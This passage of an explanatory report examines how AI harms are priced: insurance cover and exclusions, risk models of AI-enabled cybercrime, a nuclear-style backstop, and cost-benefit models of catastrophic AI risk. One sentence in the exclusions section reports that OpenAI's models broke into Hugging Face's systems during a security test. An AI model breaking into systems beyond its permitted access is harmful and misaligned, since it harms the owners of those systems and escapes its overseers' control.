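The amount of cover is also a poor guide to which harms are common. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that matched the same 55 threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions come to differ from a model's training data, yet the study found no incidents of it. Deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, and three products covered it. The records may explain part of the mismatch, since a slow decline in accuracy rarely makes the news. Drift is also easy to insure, because a company can measure a model's accuracy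 and agree in advance on the level that triggers a payment.

### Exclusions and specialist policies

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry is in policies that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues put the share at over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents as of March 2026. Insurers call this silent coverage. The policy neither includes nor excludes the risk, and the premium includes no charge for it. Who pays for a loss can then depend on how the policy defines a single word. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. CSIS reports that security chiefs were then told to check how their policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does.

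Insurers have started to remove silent coverage by excluding AI. Since 1 January 2026, insurers in the United States have been able to add a standard generative AI exclusion to general liability policies. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and The Information reported in April that regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. Insurers do not always use the exclusions that regulators approve. AIG, for example, obtained the option but said it had no current plans to use it.

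Some exclusions are very broad. One from W. R. Berkley rules out claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a shop could lose cover for a customer's fall on a wet floor if the customer alleged that an AI system had scheduled the cleaners.

A small specialist market offers some of the missing cover. Since 2018 the German reinsurer Munich Re has backed guarantees that an AI system will perform to an agreed standard. Armilla covers hallucinations and other model errors up to $25 million per client, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, offers up to $50 million. Other products are narrower. The insurer AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. An endorsement from the insurer Coalition pays for the response to a deepfake. If the deepfake tricks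 an employee into wiring money to a thief, whether the company recovers the money depends on the wording of its crime policy.

Insurers publish almost nothing about what they charge for this cover, so no reliable average premium exists. They also haven't published how claims developed over time for any of the specialist products in Leung and colleagues' study. The closest evidence to a price is a Geneva Association survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers, more than two thirds of whom said they would pay at least 10% more for generative AI cover. These answers are stated preferences about an undefined product. On the $13,600 policy in the earlier example, 10% is $1,360, while a shared model added $98,400.

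Insurers do have figures on lawsuits. Testudo, another specialist insurer, found that the cumulative number of US lawsuits involving generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Wolfe Research, an investment research firm, estimates that US businesses faced about 800 consumer lawsuits related to AI in 2025, up 140% in a year. This growth helps explain the exclusions, because past claims are a poor guide to next year's when lawsuits are increasing. But a count of lawsuits can't replace a record of payments, since the amounts vary widely. If 800 suits settled for $20,000 each, they would cost $16 million, about a hundredth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in one case.

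### What the AI developers can insure

The largest developers can buy only a fraction of the cover they might need. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

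When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, it warned that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company as saying it may not have "sufficient coverage" for the "scale of harm". Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the warning is weak evidence that a disaster is likely. It is better evidence about what insurance is available, because Anthropic knows what insurers have offered it.

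Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a clinic pays OpenAI $60,000 a year for a model and owes patients $3 million in damages because of the model's error, it can recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI. The main exception is intellectual property, where OpenAI, Anthropic and some other developers promise to cover claims against their customers. The customer still bears most of the liability for other harms, such as injury and discrimination, and may be a small business whose own insurer has recently excluded AI.

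### Why a premium is not the price of the harm

A liability insurer prices what its client may have to pay other people. Suppose an AI accounting assistant causes $40 million of expected harm a year: $30 million to the businesses that use it and $10 million to their employees and suppliers. Contracts limit what the businesses can recover from the developer to $1 million. Courts would compensate half of the harm to employees and suppliers, but victims sue and win for only a fifth of that half, which adds another $1 million. The developer's expected legal bill is therefore $2 million. If the policy's maximum payout reduces the insurer's expected share to $1.5 million, the insurer starts from that figure when setting the premium. Premiums for insurance against a company's own losses also omit part of the harm, because they don't cover losses to anyone else.

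Changing the law or the contracts would change the premium without changing the harm. If a court struck down the cap on what the businesses can recover, the developer's premium could rise many times over, and its customers might pay less for their own insurance. The biased hiring tool that cost a million applicants $30 each would add almost nothing to any premium, because few of them would sue.

The premium can also be higher than the harm, so it isn't reliable even as a minimum estimate. It includes the cost of lawyers and any statutory damages that the policy covers, which can far exceed the direct loss, as in the example of the pirated books. It also includes the risk load. In the shared-model example, the expected loss was $10,000 and the premium was $112,000.

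A refusal to insure is even harder to interpret. Car crashes kill many people every year, but insurers readily cover them because crashes are mostly independent and the records go back decades. Insurers refuse to cover a company's deliberate lies about its AI products, however small the damage, because the company could choose to cause the loss. Leung and colleagues describe exclusions as a market choice, not a finding that a risk is uninsurable. Some insurers cover many of the threats that others exclude.

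Even when an insurer refuses cover because the loss could be too large, the refusal gives only a rough minimum for the worst-case loss. Trout and colleagues think that private insurers could absorb catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars, and use $50 billion as a rule of thumb for losses that are nearly uninsurable. They put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at over $10 trillion in the United States alone. An insurer would have the same reason to refuse cover for a $60 billion disaster as for one on the scale of the pandemic.

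### Can insurers make AI safer?

Some supporters of AI insurance care more about how premiums affect developers' behaviour than about how well they measure harm. Bankruptcy limits what a developer can lose. If a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $30 billion accident, its own expected loss is only $5 million, while the expected loss to society is $30 million. The developer would not spend $20 million on a safeguard that removes the risk, but it would if the law required it to insure the full $30 billion and the insurer cut its premium by $30 million for installing the safeguard.

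This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard works. Otherwise the developer pays the same premium with or without it. Insurance then makes matters worse, because a developer that would have spent $3 million to remove its $5 million expected loss no longer has a financial reason to spend anything. This is moral hazard, and the dispute over AI insurance is largely about whether insurers can overcome it.

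Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University doubt that insurers can make AI companies safer. According to CSIS, their 2025 study of cyber insurance found that insurers competed by offering low prices and broad cover, and required little security from their clients. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance the criminals. On this account, cyber insurance grew into a large business without making companies much safer, and AI insurance could do the same.

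Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers' success as regulators depends on the type of risk and the structure of the market, and accepts that they often fail. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, which a developer may be unable to pay for and too optimistic to plan for. It should help least where accidents hurt customers, who can punish a careless company by leaving. Trout would require a few leading developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through one mutual, an insurer that its customers own. A single insurer would have no rival to undercut, and each member would have a reason to watch the others because it would help pay for their disasters. He would not let a developer meet the requirement with an insurer it owns alone, an option OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly explored.

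Trout and colleagues also defend the record of cyber insurance. The best-performing quarter of cyber insurers paid out 29% of their premiums in claims on average, well below the rest of the market. In a German survey, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. Neither figure shows that insurance itself reduced losses, which would require comparing similar companies with and without it. An insurer can lower its claims by turning away careless clients, who then suffer the same attacks without insurance. The German businesses that bought insurance may already have taken security more seriously than others.

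The sceptics have the better evidence so far, but it comes from a market unlike the one Trout proposes. Cyber insurers had thousands of clients and many competitors, whereas a mutual for AI catastrophes would have a handful of members that it could inspect closely. The mutual's weakness is that its members would share an interest in standards that cost little to meet. They would bear losses only up to the limit of their cover, and the public would bear the rest.

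Both sides want better data. Schwarcz and Wolff would make regulators collect standardized reports of AI incidents, and Trout and colleagues would make companies disclose severe ones. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that fears about insurability will prove "exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market will develop as one did for cyber risks. They may well be right about ordinary claims against individual companies, but their argument is less convincing for a failure that hits thousands of clients on the same day.

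### A backstop modelled on nuclear power

Several proposals for covering the largest AI losses are modeled on how the United States insures nuclear power. Private insurers would not fully cover the early reactors, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. Liability for an accident is now split into three layers. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, companies in the nuclear industry jointly pay the next $13 billion or so after the accident, and the government backs both layers. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a similar scheme for AI. It cites an outline by Trout and colleagues that combines about $500 million of private cover with an industry fund in the low tens of billions.

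The industry layer would be harder to build for AI. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, so a $13 billion layer comes to about $130 million per reactor. If five AI developers shared a $20 billion layer, each would owe $4 billion after a disaster. If the disaster bankrupted the developer that caused it, the other four would owe $5 billion each, perhaps just as they were losing customers.

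CSIS also points out that reactors are in known locations and one agency oversees them all, whereas a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies across every industry. The law would have to define in advance which of those losses counted as one AI catastrophe. Vague wording can lead to expensive litigation. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an act-of-war exclusion applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion.

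A government backstop can make developers and insurers less careful long before anyone claims on it. CSIS argues that the backstop would cost nothing if private insurance proved sufficient, because it would never be used. CSIS also cites a warning from Trout and colleagues that the federal backstop for terrorism insurance acts as a subsidy and may have created moral hazard. Using the industry's money before the government's reduces this problem for losses up to about $20 billion. Above that level, developers would have no more of their own money at stake.

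Leung and colleagues expect a public backstop to come last among six possible arrangements, after contractual promises, spreading work across several models, mutuals, shared reinsurance and catastrophe bonds. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn a high return but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs, so the bond's price could show how large they think the risk is. Nobody has yet found a suitable trigger for an AI catastrophe bond, because an outage may not cause large losses and a model can cause them while working normally.

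A backstop would make insurance easier to buy, but it would leave the worst outcomes without a price. In a $500 billion disaster, private insurers and a $20 billion industry fund would pay about 4% of the loss. Premiums would reflect only that 4% unless the government charged for covering the rest. The nuclear scheme has earned the government modest net revenue, but that does not show the charge was high enough for a disaster that has not happened.

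## Risk models that express AI misuse in dollars

Insurers price only the losses their policies would cover, while researchers who model AI misuse try to estimate the whole loss, including losses to people who will never sue or make a claim. Most of this work concerns cybercrime, where much of the harm is financial and decades of past incidents provide some data.

The models share a simple formula:

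expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Researchers apply a risk model twice, once assuming that criminals don't use AI and once assuming that they do. The difference is the harm that AI adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 10 attackers each launch 200 attacks a year, 6.4% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs $0.8 million. That makes 2,000 attacks, 128 successes and about $102 million of harm a year.

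Suppose this is the harm without AI, and AI then lets each attacker launch 250 attacks and raises the success rate to 8%. The harm rises by about $58 million, to $160 million. Either change alone would add about $26 million, but together they add more than twice that because the extra attacks also succeed more often.

### Six steps from a scenario to a sum

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) set out the full method behind this example in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They first choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, victim and attack. Their example lists allow 560 combinations, so they keep a small set that seems realistic, resembles past crimes or shows how AI might help. The cybercrime paper models nine scenarios.

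The second step is to break each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each launches per year, the chance of success and the harm per success. An attack usually has several stages that must all work, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If four stages each succeed half the time, about 6% of attacks succeed. If AI raises the chance at one stage from 50% to 75%, the overall rate rises to about 9%.

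Next, the researchers estimate every quantity for a world without AI, using past incidents and expert review. In the fourth step they choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. A useful benchmark must be relevant to the scenario, accepted by other researchers, and still too hard for the best systems to master.

The fifth step, estimating the effect of AI, takes the most work. The researchers pick about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they ask experts what value a given quantity would take if that task were the hardest an AI system could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. The experts then discuss their answers and can revise them. One scenario can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

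The last step combines the experts' answers by simulation. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the total harm. Repeating this many times gives the likelihood of each level of harm, based on the group's views. Using one expert at a time keeps each person's estimates together, which affects the result. Suppose an optimist expects 1,000 attacks with a 2% success rate, a pessimist expects 5,000 with a 10% success rate, and each success costs $1 million. Their totals are $20 million and $500 million, which average $260 million. Averaging their inputs first would give 3,000 attacks at 6%, or $180 million.

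For the cybercrime paper, nine experts estimated one of the nine scenarios. They disagreed much more about the number of attacks and the damage than about the chance of success. Their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so the estimates are weakest for the most capable AI systems. To cover more scenarios, the researchers had AI models simulate experts. The simulated experts predicted less total harm and expressed less uncertainty than the human ones. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

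The method probably underestimates harm when a few very large attacks cause most of the damage. The experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, not the full spread of possible attacks, so Murray and colleagues would model extreme losses separately. Their method also leaves out the likelihood that a higher success rate would attract more attackers.

### What cybercrime costs without AI

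To convert a percentage increase in cybercrime into dollars, researchers need to know how much cybercrime already costs. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 estimates and found that published figures ranged from tens of billions of dollars a year to tens of trillions. One estimate, from the research organisation RAND, was $22.5 trillion, or about 22% of world output. RAND reached that figure by applying the losses from unusually costly incidents to whole industries.

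Lukosiute and colleagues built their own estimate mainly from surveys of random samples, which also capture crimes that victims never reported. For businesses, they started with a British government survey of 2,180 firms. It found that 43% had experienced a breach or attack in the past year, that 16% of those had suffered some harm, and that the worst incident cost the harmed firms £8,260 on average.

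| Step | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Worst attack, averaged over all firms | 43% × 16% × £8,260, in dollars | $726 per firm |
| All attacks on the firm | 3 times the worst attack | $2,178 per firm |
| All British firms with employees | 1.4 million firms | $3.0 billion |
| British economy, including government | 1.8 times the total for firms | $5.5 billion |
| World | 32 times the British total | $176 billion |

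The resulting estimate is roughly $200 billion. The second step is the least certain because the survey recorded only the cost of each firm's worst attack. Firms that reported attacks had about 20 a year on average, and the factor of three is a guess at how much the other attacks add. The world total would be $59 billion if the worst attack accounted for the whole cost, and about $1.2 trillion if all 20 attacks cost the same.

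For individuals, the researchers used a 2020 survey of about 10,000 American adults, who had lost an average of $49 each to six types of cybercrime. They adjusted this figure for inflation and other types of cybercrime, then scaled it up to the world, which gave another $200 billion or so. This estimate may be far too low because it assumes that the six types make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals, which is the paper's figure for 2019. Using its 2024 figure of 14% would give about $440 billion.

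The remaining $100 billion is spending on prevention. Organisations spend about $200 billion a year on cybersecurity, but the researchers assume that half of this goes on dealing with attacks, and the business figure already includes that half. The three parts add up to about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion.

Reported losses are much lower. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in losses in 2024, mostly from Americans. Many victims never report a crime, and the reports mainly cover money that criminals took, not the cost of repairs or prevention. If losses are the same share of national income in other countries, worldwide losses would be $631 billion if victims report one crime in ten, or $70 billion if they report nine in ten. The $631 billion estimate may be too high, because people who lose a lot are probably more likely to report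 it.

The $500 billion estimate leaves out stolen trade secrets, damaged reputations, victims' distress and the suffering of people trafficked to work in scam operations. Lukosiute and colleagues think the harms they could not price may well exceed the direct costs they counted. But the estimate counts stolen money in full, so it comes closer to measuring what victims lose and spend than what society loses.

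The effect of AI would be hard to detect in these totals. A 20% increase would cost another $100 billion a year, but the confidence interval is nine times as wide. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest watching for other signs, such as changes in how fraud operations hire, and asking a standing panel of experts to judge whether AI has raised the damage.

### An estimate of $67.9 billion a year

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use the $500 billion baseline to estimate how much harm a leading AI model would add if the public had access to it. They assume a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. They divide the baseline among ten types of attack and calculate the harm from additional attacks of each type:

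added harm = usual attempts × extra share due to AI × success rate with AI × harm per success

The estimate for the type that contributes most starts from an assumed 80 million attempts a year without AI. AI adds 20%, or 16 million, and 12% of these succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, so the added harm is $19.2 billion. The added harm from all ten types is $67.9 billion a year, nearly 14% of the baseline.

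Most of that figure does not depend on any test of the model. In a controlled trial, Mythos Preview completed a long simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and the researchers use this 60% success rate for two of the ten types, which together contribute $18 billion. The same calculation would still give $49.9 billion for a model that never completed the simulation, because nearly three quarters of the total comes from assumptions about common, high-volume crime.

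The success rate of 60% is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues estimated it by multiplying the chances of success at each stage and got 8.4%, a figure that would reduce the total to about $52 billion. The formula counts only additional attacks, so it leaves out any help that AI gives to criminals who would have attacked anyway. If those criminals' success rates rose to the levels that the paper assumes for the additional attacks, the total would increase to about $164 billion.

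The $67.9 billion figure also leaves out the use of AI for defence. The researchers believe that defensive AI works best against high-volume crime, though they have no measurement to support this. If it cancelled a quarter of the added harm from such crime, the total would fall to $55.5 billion. Cancelling half would reduce it to $43.1 billion, and three quarters to $30.7 billion. Defensive AI could also prevent crimes that don't involve AI. A 14% cut in the $500 billion baseline would offset the entire $67.9 billion.

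The estimate depends even more on who can use the model. The table shows the added annual harm for three baseline values.

| Access to the model | $100 billion baseline | $500 billion baseline | $1 trillion baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access through the developer | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
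| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

Safeguards would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a reference point from California's SB 53. Nobody has measured how well vetting or filters keep criminals out. Anterola and colleagues call their inputs "author-calibrated priors", meaning their own starting assumptions, and warn against using them for release decisions without independent checks.

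GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* gives a narrower estimate, for self-spreading software that destroys data. The research institute asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and forecasters to suppose that AI had made a key capability widely available. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI concludes that AI could plausibly add billions of dollars of damage a year, with high uncertainty. Adding this to the $67.9 billion could count some attacks twice.

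### Why biological risk stays in casualties

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues use the same formula but measure harm in casualties. They don't convert deaths to dollars because that would add another disputable number, but they note that anyone who wants a dollar figure can apply a VSL. A hundred expected deaths would come to $1.42 billion at the US Department of Transportation's VSL and $270 million at the OECD's world average. A reader who saw only the dollar total and thought it too high could not tell whether the researchers had overestimated the deaths or overvalued each one.

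Anterola and colleagues also have no casualty estimate to convert into dollars. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to show reliably how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many people they typically kill. Experts can estimate all three, but nobody can check their estimates against real attacks. The paper therefore sets out the structure of the calculation and leaves the number of attempts and the casualties per attack blank.

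The paper describes expected harm as a common measure for cyber and biological risks, but it does not convert deaths into dollars. A developer cannot compare expected deaths with $67.9 billion until someone chooses a value of a statistical life (VSL), and existing VSLs are a doubtful guide to valuing mass deaths. Other risk models also leave the choice of unit to their users. For example, *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) defines AI risk as expected loss but does not supply the scale of harm that its system needs.

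### Disasters that nobody has imagined

These models cover only attacks that someone has thought of. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that this is the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic harm from AI, because analysts cannot assign a probability to an event they have not imagined. They propose that one team write detailed accounts of possible disasters and that insurance underwriters then estimate how likely and costly each one is. The two groups would repeat this regularly to expand the list of known dangers.

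American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme asks them to estimate their losses from written scenarios, including one in which radioactive material contaminates part of Atlanta. No such attack has happened there, so the insurers cannot rely on past claims.

The calculation uses a standard insurance model, in which the expected annual loss is the average number of disasters per year times their average cost. Suppose past events suggest one AI disaster every 20 years at an average cost of $10 billion, for an expected loss of $500 million a year. The writers then describe a new kind of disaster, and the underwriters give it a 1-in-1,000 chance each year and a cost of $2 trillion. This single scenario adds $2 billion a year, making the total expected loss five times as large.

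A vivid story can make a disaster seem more likely than it is, even though every added detail makes that exact course of events less likely. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and the underwriters to work independently, which should reduce this bias. They also expect detailed accounts to temper pessimism, because underwriters can give implausible ones little weight. But the underwriters would have no more data on AI disasters than anyone else, and they would have to avoid counting one disaster twice when two stories overlap. The proposal is therefore better at finding overlooked dangers than at pricing them reliably.

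### False precision

A figure such as $67.9 billion can look more precise than it is, because the baseline behind it is uncertain by a factor of ten. Dividing the baseline into ten types of attack also adds less evidence than it seems to, because Anterola and colleagues chose the inputs so that the total would come to $500 billion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores". It adds that one AI risk may involve many interacting scenarios and that good practice in risk management does not require a single value.

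The main reply is that verbal estimates obscure even more. Two people can agree that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime even if one expects a 5% rise and the other expects 500%. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. In a small test of this idea, reported in their methodology paper, they asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the explanations. The expert objected to all three. With only one reviewer, the test is weak evidence that experts can spot wrong estimates.

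The $67.9 billion estimate supports the reply. Because Anterola and colleagues published their inputs, readers can see that most of the total comes from assumptions about high-volume crime rather than from the test of the model. A rating of "severe" would have hidden this. But readers lose this benefit when someone quotes the total without the inputs.

Murray and colleagues also argue that observed losses can prove a model's estimate wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and losses stay flat, the model probably has a serious error. But a 14% rise would be too small to detect given the uncertainty about the baseline, so observed losses are unlikely to confirm or refute the $67.9 billion figure soon.

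Rough figures can still support a decision if the decision would be the same across the plausible range. At the lowest baseline, and with a tenth of the assumed extra attacks, public access to a model like Mythos Preview would still add about $1.4 billion a year in harm before any benefit from defensive AI, which is above the $1 billion reference point. The estimate for vetted customers is much less secure. It is $630 million at the highest baseline, so if vetting let through twice as much misuse as the researchers assume, the harm would be about $1.3 billion. A developer that wanted to rely on vetting would first need to measure how often criminals get past it.

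## Cost-benefit estimates for catastrophic AI risk

Most risk models of AI misuse don't put a price on mass deaths, but some economists do. They assume a probability of catastrophe, price the lives at stake using the value of a statistical life (VSL), and calculate how much it would be worth spending to make the catastrophe less likely.

If an American life is valued at $10 million, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). Spread over the 10 to 20 years in which an AI catastrophe might occur, that is roughly 6% to 12% of income a year. This estimate does not account for how effective the spending would be. The Stanford economist Charles Jones turned this simple calculation into a full model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025).

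Jones took the idea from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. Lost economic activity cost the United States nearly 4% of GDP, which he treats as a price Americans paid to limit deaths. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile. He is cautious about the comparison, since the pandemic was short and nobody had shown that 4% was the right amount. In 2020, he and two colleagues had estimated that society would pay 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%. People also stayed at home because the virus was already killing their neighbours, whereas spending on AI safety has to come before anyone has seen the disaster.

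### A choice between consumption and survival

In the model, a typical person divides an income between consumption, c, and spending to reduce the risk of extinction, x. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of several years. The person chooses c and x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consuming now, and δ(x) is the chance of extinction, which falls as x rises. V is the value of the rest of the person's life if humanity survives, and β reduces it slightly because it lies in the future. The person should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar does as much good there as it would in consumption. This condition gives a rule for s, the best share of income to spend on safety:

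s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

The left side is spending on safety divided by consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones takes 0.01 as a cautious minimum, which means that 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. For the risk itself he uses a 1% chance of extinction over the next two decades. He measures the value of life in years of consumption. The average American consumed $56,000 in 2023, so a life worth $10 million equals about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three terms gives his lower bound:

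0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

US GDP is about $31 trillion, so 1.8% of it is roughly $550 billion a year. In a January 2025 draft, Jones called spending at least this much "likely optimal". By March he had softened this to "could be optimal", though his numbers were the same.

### From the rule to 15.8% of GDP

The lower bound treats effectiveness as fixed, but the first dollars spent on safety should help more than later ones. The full model therefore needs a curve that links spending to risk. In the baseline case, the extinction risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it. Each year's worth of GDP halves whatever is left of the removable part:

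risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^g

where g is total spending in years of GDP. The danger arrives after ten years. By then a 40-year-old who would have lived another 40 years has only 30 left, so the model lowers the value of life from $10 million to $7.5 million, or about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Sacrifices also hurt more as they grow. If a person's consumption halves, each remaining dollar becomes four times as valuable to them.

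On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when one assumption changes.

| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP per year | Extinction risk left |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
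| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including an initial risk from 0% to 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the proportion of runs with a best share of zero fell to 12.8%.

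In the model, optimal safety spending is zero if the initial risk is only 0.1%, or if spending is five times less effective than in the baseline. Extinction would still be harmful in these cases, but even the first dollar spent on safety would reduce the risk by an amount worth less than a dollar.

The main results have not changed since. Jones places the danger in the next "decade or two" in the published chapter, compared with the next decade in the drafts. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports that Jones recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The article gives the same average of just over 8% of GDP, with spending at zero in about a third of the model's runs.

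### Ten years of cost against one year of income

The baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. For someone with an income of $85,000, spending 15.8% of it each year for ten years comes to about $134,000. That spending cuts the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. By Jones's own arithmetic, removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000.

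The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. The model treats ten years as a single period, so giving up 15.8% of income means giving up 1.58 years of income. But the value of life is entered as 180 times one year's consumption, when it should be entered as 18 times ten years' consumption. This makes the benefits of spending look ten times too large relative to the costs.

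With the correction, the best amount to spend in the baseline is nothing. Spending a whole year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is worth at most $25,000 to a person whose share of the cost is $85,000. Even the first dollar, which is the most effective, buys a reduction in risk worth only about 42 cents. The best amount also falls to zero in every other row of the table except the last, which counts a future generation. There it falls from 29.5% to about 4.9%. The lower bound of 1.8% is right for a one-year programme, but for a ten-year programme it becomes 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year.

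With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. The corrected model gives spending of 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk, and the original 15.8% at a 10% risk. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the questions were not limited to the next decade. His results therefore fit the beliefs of many AI researchers better than they fit the 1% risk he chose as a cautious assumption.

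How much safety the money buys matters as much as the size of the risk, but the model uses no data on it. The assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk is a guess, and it implies that the first billion dollars would reduce risk little more than the last. Real programmes can start with the cheapest measures. Suppose $31 billion, a thousandth of a year's GDP, would pay for security and testing that cut the risk from 1% to 0.99%. That would cost each American about $91 and be worth $1,000 to each of them. On Jones's curve, the same sum would buy only about $35 of benefit per person. A government could therefore reject an economy-wide programme on the scale Jones describes and still find particular measures excellent value.

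### The case for particular measures

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to assess whether particular measures are worth their cost. They conclude that the US government should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations are given no weight.

They start from published estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Their argument turns these into a risk for one American in one decade:

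- If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them for a century is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. That leaves a 17% chance of at least one.
- A constant risk that adds up to 17% over ten decades is about 1.85% per decade.
- A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion people. The world population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so each person's chance of dying in one is at least 5/9 × 1.85%, or 1.03%.
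- About 6% of Americans will die of something else in that time, which brings the figure to roughly 1%.

A 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe over a decade is about ten times an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same period. If a life is valued at $10 million, a measure that cut the AI risk by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $10,000 per person, or $3.4 trillion across 340 million Americans.

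AI accounts for more than half of the total. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three, since nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens already exist while human-level AI does not. Ord's 10% is the product of two judgements: a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. Surveys are not much more reliable. In an earlier one, machine learning researchers' answers shifted implausibly with small changes in the wording.

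The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful. If most of the danger from AI lies more than ten years away, the risk for this decade is below the average, though fast progress in AI has made that less likely. A constant risk of 10% per century is about 1% per decade from AI alone, below the 2.4% at which spending starts to be justified on Jones's corrected curve.

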